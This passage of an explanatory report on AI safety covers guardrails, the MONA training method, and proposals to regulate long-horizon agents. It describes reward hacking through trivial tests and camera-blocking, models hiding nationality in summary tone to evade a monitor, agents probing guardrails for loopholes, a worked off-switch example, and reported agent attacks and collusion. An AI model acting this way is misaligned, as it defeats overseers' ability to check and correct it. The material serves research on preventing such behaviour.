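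In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, to develop Scientist AI. The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no working system. The slot machine example shows how the veto behaves when a computer can list every theory and calculate its weight, which is impossible for most real decisions.

### Objections and replies

**Nobody has an accurate model of human society.** Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can allow for many possible human reactions, as the battery's model does with demand. They add that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

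The first reply works when the range of reactions is narrow. But if an agent proposes to email 10,000 employees, a model that allows for every possible reaction will include some disasters, and the verifier will reject the email. The second reply does not account for the fact that a dangerous agent needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that is reliable for every plan it might approve. The agent's own model may also be hidden in its weights, and extracting it is impractical for now.

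**Specifications leave things out.** The battery could stay within both limits while using up the reserve that a care home needs in a power cut. Bengio and colleagues think it "appears impossible" to write down the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. They propose describing harm in ordinary language and having the Scientist AI consider several interpretations. A cautious guardrail could then refuse any action that is harmful under at least one credible interpretation. This helps when the description is vague, but it doesn't help when the description omits something relevant, such as the care home's need for the reserve.

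Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need some statement of what the system should do. If that statement is explicit, regulators and the public can read it, and the care home's manager can object to it before anyone switches the system on.

**A proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate.** Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware. Separate proofs can also fail when people combine the systems they cover, which *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* attributes to incompatible assumptions. Suppose a second battery is added to the same transformer. Each verifier assumes that its own battery can use all of the spare 60 kW, so both approve charging at that rate and the load reaches 560 kW. The monitor and backup controller help with such errors if they can react before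 damage occurs.

**A predictor can become an agent** if it learns to influence the world so that its forecasts come true. For example, a forecast of a power shortage might cause the shortage by leading people to charge their cars early. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the predictor's training objective independent of what happens after it answers. They would also ask it to predict what would happen if its answer had no effect.

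These measures reduce the risk that training produces hidden goals, but they can't control what users do. Someone who repeatedly asks which action would make the most money and then carries it out has built an agent from a predictor. Using the system only as a guardrail that answers questions about harm is safer than giving users open access to all of it.

Like OpenAI's long-running model in its sandbox, a persistent agent could also keep trying variations of a harmful plan until one got past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues list this search for loopholes as an open problem. Reporting the guardrail's repeated refusals to a person would help.

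**Checking takes time.** The battery's verifier has 15 minutes, but a software agent may act every second. Ammann is betting that AI can do the slow work of finding certificates, which a small trusted program can then check quickly. This approach is most promising for systems, like the battery, that reuse the same certificate many times.

A Scientist AI has a harder task, because it must weigh a huge number of theories and search for the most worrying credible one each time. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the answers in advance. This would be much faster, but the network would make errors, and nobody has yet shown how to adjust the guarantee to account for them.

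### Whether better predictions make a system safer

All these proposals assume that a more accurate world model would make the checked system safer. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 163 works on world-model safety, warn that predictive accuracy alone can't show that a system is safer. A prediction affects safety only through several other stages, including the system's memory, its planning, the action it takes and the feedback it receives.

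A new model that halved the average error in the battery's demand forecasts would still be less safe if it missed the peaks on unusually cold evenings. The slot machine example also shows that a perfect prediction of risk isn't enough if the guardrail's limit is too high.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues separate evidence about a world model's predictions from evidence about the resulting plans, the system's behaviour and its safety in operation. Most of the measurements of world models described so far, such as Dreamer 4's video quality and Qwen-AgentWorld's accuracy, are evidence about predictions. Wang and colleagues cite SafeDreamer as an example of evidence about planning, but SafeDreamer combines a world model with a safety budget, so either could explain a reduction in collisions. They find that researchers still need measurements that connect a model's behaviour to the safety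 of the whole system in use.

World models that represent objects and occupied space make it easier to write a rule such as "keep a metre away from people", but they can miss rare or hidden objects. Neither a guardrail nor a simulator used for testing should share a network with the agent it checks.

A direct test would change only the world model and keep the agent, specification and verifier the same. Researchers could then count how many harmful actions the verifier approved and how many useful ones it refused, first in simulation and then in cautious real-world trials. For the battery, they would compare overloads and lost income over a winter, including the cold evenings.

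## Training and regulating AI for shorter horizons

A guardrail can block a harmful plan only after an agent has proposed it. Developers could also change the training so that it never rewards agents for long strategies their overseers don't understand. Some researchers would go further and ban developers from building the most capable long-term planners. Others doubt that today's training gives agents long-term aims at all.

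### How distant rewards teach hidden strategies

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that arrive later in the run. An agent can therefore learn to cut down a tree because it will need a pickaxe many steps later. It can also learn to cover a camera because this will let it cheat later, even if nobody rewards it directly for covering cameras.

An agent is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Such hacks are hard to catch because an early step can weaken the checks on later ones. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward when they notice it, which doesn't work for hacks they miss.

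People may also be unable to tell a hack from a good idea. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves, known as Move 37, looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move, but when a reward only roughly measures what people want, a strange strategy with a high score may be exploiting a fault in the measure.

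Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It credits each action only with the reward for that step. To make up for the lost foresight, an overseer (a person or another AI model) predicts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task and scores it. In situation s, training favours the action a that maximises

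r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. In practice, developers cut each recorded run into single steps, add the approval scores and train in the usual way. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if their steps look promising to the overseer.

### An exploit in two steps

Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts lists of numbers. At step 1 it writes tests for the program, and an overseer scores them. At step 2 it writes the program, and its reward is the share of those tests that the program passes. (This simplifies one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, and the numbers are invented.)

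The agent can write varied tests or ten copies of a trivial test in which the list is already sorted. The overseer slightly prefers the varied tests but doesn't realise that the trivial ones make cheating possible. The agent is still a poor programmer, so its best honest program would pass only 60 percent of the varied tests. A program that returns every list unchanged would pass all the trivial ones.

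| Tests | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | What ordinary training compares | What MONA compares at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to write trivial tests because they lead to a higher total reward. With MONA, it learns to write varied tests and then, at step 2, the best program it can. The MONA agent receives less total reward, but its program sorts lists.

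The overseer never has to discover the trick, but her judgement still matters. If she scored the trivial tests 0.9, MONA would also teach the agent to write them. On the podcast AXRP (2025), host Daniel Filan explained that this should be uncommon because tampering with a reward takes effort up front, which usually earns little reward at the time.

Lowering the discount factor is a weaker remedy than MONA, which removes the later reward from the calculation completely. The trivial tests lower the agent's reward by 0.1 at step 1 and raise it by 0.4 at step 2, so ordinary training favours them whenever the discount factor is above 0.25. With Dreamer 4's factor of 0.997, training would still favour them if the second reward came 461 steps after the first.

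### Results in three test environments

In the coding experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, ten times with each method. They told it to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to improve it. After about 500 training steps, the models trained the ordinary way typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, one tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA models earned lower rewards in training but wrote better programs, according to a separate set of high-quality tests.

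The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

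The MONA models roughly reached this limit. The ordinarily trained models exceeded it and almost never triggered the monitor, because they conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant was a teacher whose income exceeded her expenses by only $355 a year. Her summary cited a "very low debt-to-income ratio" as a strength when the application listed her as Welsh, and "very little disposable income" as a weakness when it listed her as English. Changing the nationality on the applications made the ordinary models perform much worse but hardly affected the MONA models.

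In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, but the model still hid nationality. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training. A model may therefore hide its reasoning even if developers never penalise it for revealing that reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers not to combine a monitor's rewards with full-length reinforcement learning unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning.

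The third environment was a four-by-four grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera and then push in both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers trained the agent to optimize rewards over more steps, it learned to block the camera. MONA also corrected an agent that always cheated at the start of training, so it can remove cheating as well as keep agents from discovering it.

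In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the grid results using the original team's released data. The agent trained in the ordinary way cheated in 91.5 percent of games, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent. This confirms the published contrast but is not an independent replication, because Heath did not retrain those agents at full length.

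The researchers designed all three environments to allow a hack, and the two with language models last only two steps. A further experiment, in which agents could profit by colluding in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced stable collusion for MONA to prevent. So there is good evidence that MONA can remove the incentive for a multi-step hack, but these experiments don't show that it works for a language model that takes thousands of steps.

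### Where the approval comes from

In MONA, the overseer has to predict how a step will turn out when deciding whether to approve it. If the overseer waits to see the outcome, the later reward gets back into the training. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with the loan applications. They had a frozen model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the approval score. The model in training again learned to convey nationality.

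A better predictor can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer bases her approval on a prediction market. Traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet that the summary will earn a high reward, without telling her why. She would then reward a hack she doesn't understand.

The safest approach is to approve a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task herself, but this rules out most plans she couldn't have carried out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for her to judge a step by how useful it would be if the agent continued the work. Either way, at 30 seconds per step, a person would need nearly 17 hours to approve a single run of 2,000 steps.

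Developers would therefore want to train a model to give the approval. Heath tried this in the grid environment. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so more training might help. The lack of cheating isn't very reassuring, because an agent that usually fails at the task may not have learned enough to cheat.

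Even with good approval, MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. At step 2, for example, the sorting agent could write a program that recognises the test lists and returns stored answers. An agent can also gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. Developers therefore need to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be very restrictive for an agent that can do serious damage in one step.

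### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best possible strategy if the overseer's predictions were perfect. They also prove that if the overseer's approval reflects how well an expert would do from each new situation, a MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. MONA can therefore improve on imitation, but an agent is unlikely to learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see. AlphaGo's Move 37, for example, would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

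Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and senior author of the MONA paper, accepts this trade-off. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that brilliant insights and brilliant reward hacks look basically the same to an observer, so preventing the hacks means losing some of the insights. An agent can recover some of the lost insights by explaining its plan to the overseer, but this also gives it more opportunity to mislead her.

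Shah also suspects that MONA would make today's agents more capable, though the paper did not test this. When a reward arrives at the end of a long run, ordinary training has to infer which of many actions earned it. Step-by-step scores provide this information directly.

MONA's usefulness probably depends on the task. It adds little when a computer can check a mathematical proof, because developers can then safely reward a step that nobody understood at the time. It is more useful for a job such as managing a company's suppliers, where a good-looking result may hide serious damage.

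The MONA paper advises against using MONA on current systems, because better monitoring should be enough for now. That advice dates from January 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the interview, Shah said it was "quite plausible" that developers should already use MONA if multi-step reward hacking becomes a big problem.

### A ban on the most capable planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call for a legal limit in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). They argue that if an agent's objective is to maximise its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their control over it. They extend the argument to *long-term planning agents* in general, however developers build them.

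Here is a made-up example of why the horizon matters. An agent earns one point a day, and people plan to switch it off after 30 days. It could disable the off switch, but it would lose 20 points by doing so.

| Horizon | Points if it leaves the switch alone | Points if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 | −13 |
| 50 days | 30 | 30 |
| 365 days | 30 | 345 |

An agent that counts rewards over a year has a strong reason to touch the switch, but one that counts them over a week has none.

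Cohen and colleagues think testing is unlikely to reveal this danger in a sufficiently capable agent. An agent that plans far ahead could behave well in a test because passing would help it later. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build such agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

If tests are unreliable, a regulator has to identify these agents mainly from how developers build them. None of the three kinds of horizon provides a simple rule:

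- A limit on the planning horizon would miss any policy that acts without searching ahead.
- A limit on the training horizon would be easy to write, because developers know their discount factors and the length of their training runs. But agents can still learn long chains of behaviour under such a limit, as DreamerV3 did.
- METR's time horizon comes closest to measuring the ability in question, but METR can't measure it reliably above 16 hours.

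Controls on computing power are easier to enforce, but they would also apply to large systems that only make predictions, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, criticises using computing scale as a stand-in for harm and proposes basing rules on the sequences of actions an agent takes autonomously. An inspector could check these sequences in the agent's logs, although a developer might evade a limit by splitting a long run into several short ones.

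Shah is more optimistic about testing. He thinks a global pause is unlikely mainly because people disagree about the danger, and that good scientific evidence would do the most to settle that disagreement. He would check whether each further step in scaling up AI is safe. If Cohen and colleagues are right about testing, this evidence might not arrive in time. Shah accepts that an AI system might behave well until it was powerful enough to misbehave successfully, but he expects many of the underlying problems, such as the difficulty of overseeing it, to show up earlier.

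### Whether short training gives short-term aims

Shah also disagrees that current training is likely to produce the aims that Cohen and colleagues fear. He agrees that developers could easily, by accident, train a model to deceive people, but he expects the model to learn to seek a high score within the length of its training runs. Taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal.

Wiblin, who conducted the interview, published it in June 2026 with a summary that gives the current length of reinforcement learning runs as "a week at most". Shah is less definite in the transcript, where he says that developers won't train on year-long runs and that "maybe" they will train on runs of "a week or a month at most". He said this before Anthropic released the third version of its safety policy in February 2026, so it is weak evidence about training at the end of 2026. OpenAI's July account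 of its persistent model describes agents that may act for days or even weeks, but this concerns their use and doesn't show how long the training runs were.

The incidents of 2026 mostly fit Shah's prediction, because OpenAI's persistent model and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly pursuing their current tasks or test scores. But some of the attacking agents put their own tests at risk to help the group, which is hard to explain if each was seeking its own short-term reward.

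An agent with a short horizon can still gain by resisting control. In the off-switch example, suppose the agent loses only 2 points by disabling the switch, and people plan to switch it off after three days. Over a week, the agent earns 5 points if it disables the switch and 3 if it doesn't. More capable agents would probably lose fewer points by taking such actions.

Agents can also pursue aims that last longer than their training runs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time yet produce coherent paragraphs. MONA relies on the same effect, since its agents learn to follow long plans from rewards for single steps. The theorem about agents with immediate goals therefore doesn't cover them. Shah concedes that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and that no argument rules this out.

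People can also create a long-term agent by chaining short tasks. Suppose a company uses an agent to run its online shop, with the aim of doubling its market share in a year. Every Monday a new run reads that aim and the previous run's notes, and it writes new notes before ending on Friday. No run lasts more than five days, but the system pursues the same aim all year. If one week's run signs a contract that a supplier can't easily leave, a later run can take advantage of that.

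This arrangement is easier to oversee than an aim hidden in a network's weights, because the manager can read the notes and change the aim on any Monday. But the agent writes the notes and may leave out the contract's purpose. A monitor therefore needs to follow the work across runs, just as it would need to compare the runs of agents working in a group.

Shah's argument is a good reason not to assume that current training produces agents bent on taking over the world. But it isn't strong enough to guarantee safety, especially if developers lengthen their training runs.

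### The cost of holding back alone

The traits that make long-horizon agents valuable also make them hard to oversee. Customers want an agent that can finish a day's work from one instruction, and researchers want one that keeps trying, as OpenAI's persistent model did with the Erdős conjecture. If one company limited its agents to short tasks, many of its customers could take the same work to a competitor, possibly one with weaker monitoring.

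OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading developer will accept some delay for safety. But those pauses lasted days or weeks, whereas a developer that used MONA might have weaker agents for as long as its competitors didn't use it. When Shah discussed a different limit, on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, he preferred an industry standard to action by a single company because a standard would be "much more stable". The same reasoning applies to training horizons. A legal ban would have to cover every country where developers could get the necessary computing power.

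A single developer can still restrict the agents it uses internally, since this would lose it fewer customers than restricting the agents it sells. Shah thinks a misaligned model could cause trouble more easily inside the company, where it has more permissions. A developer could, for example, use MONA to train the agents that maintain its monitoring systems and continue to sell agents trained in the ordinary way. But its own research might slow down, and its customers would get no protection from the agents they buy.
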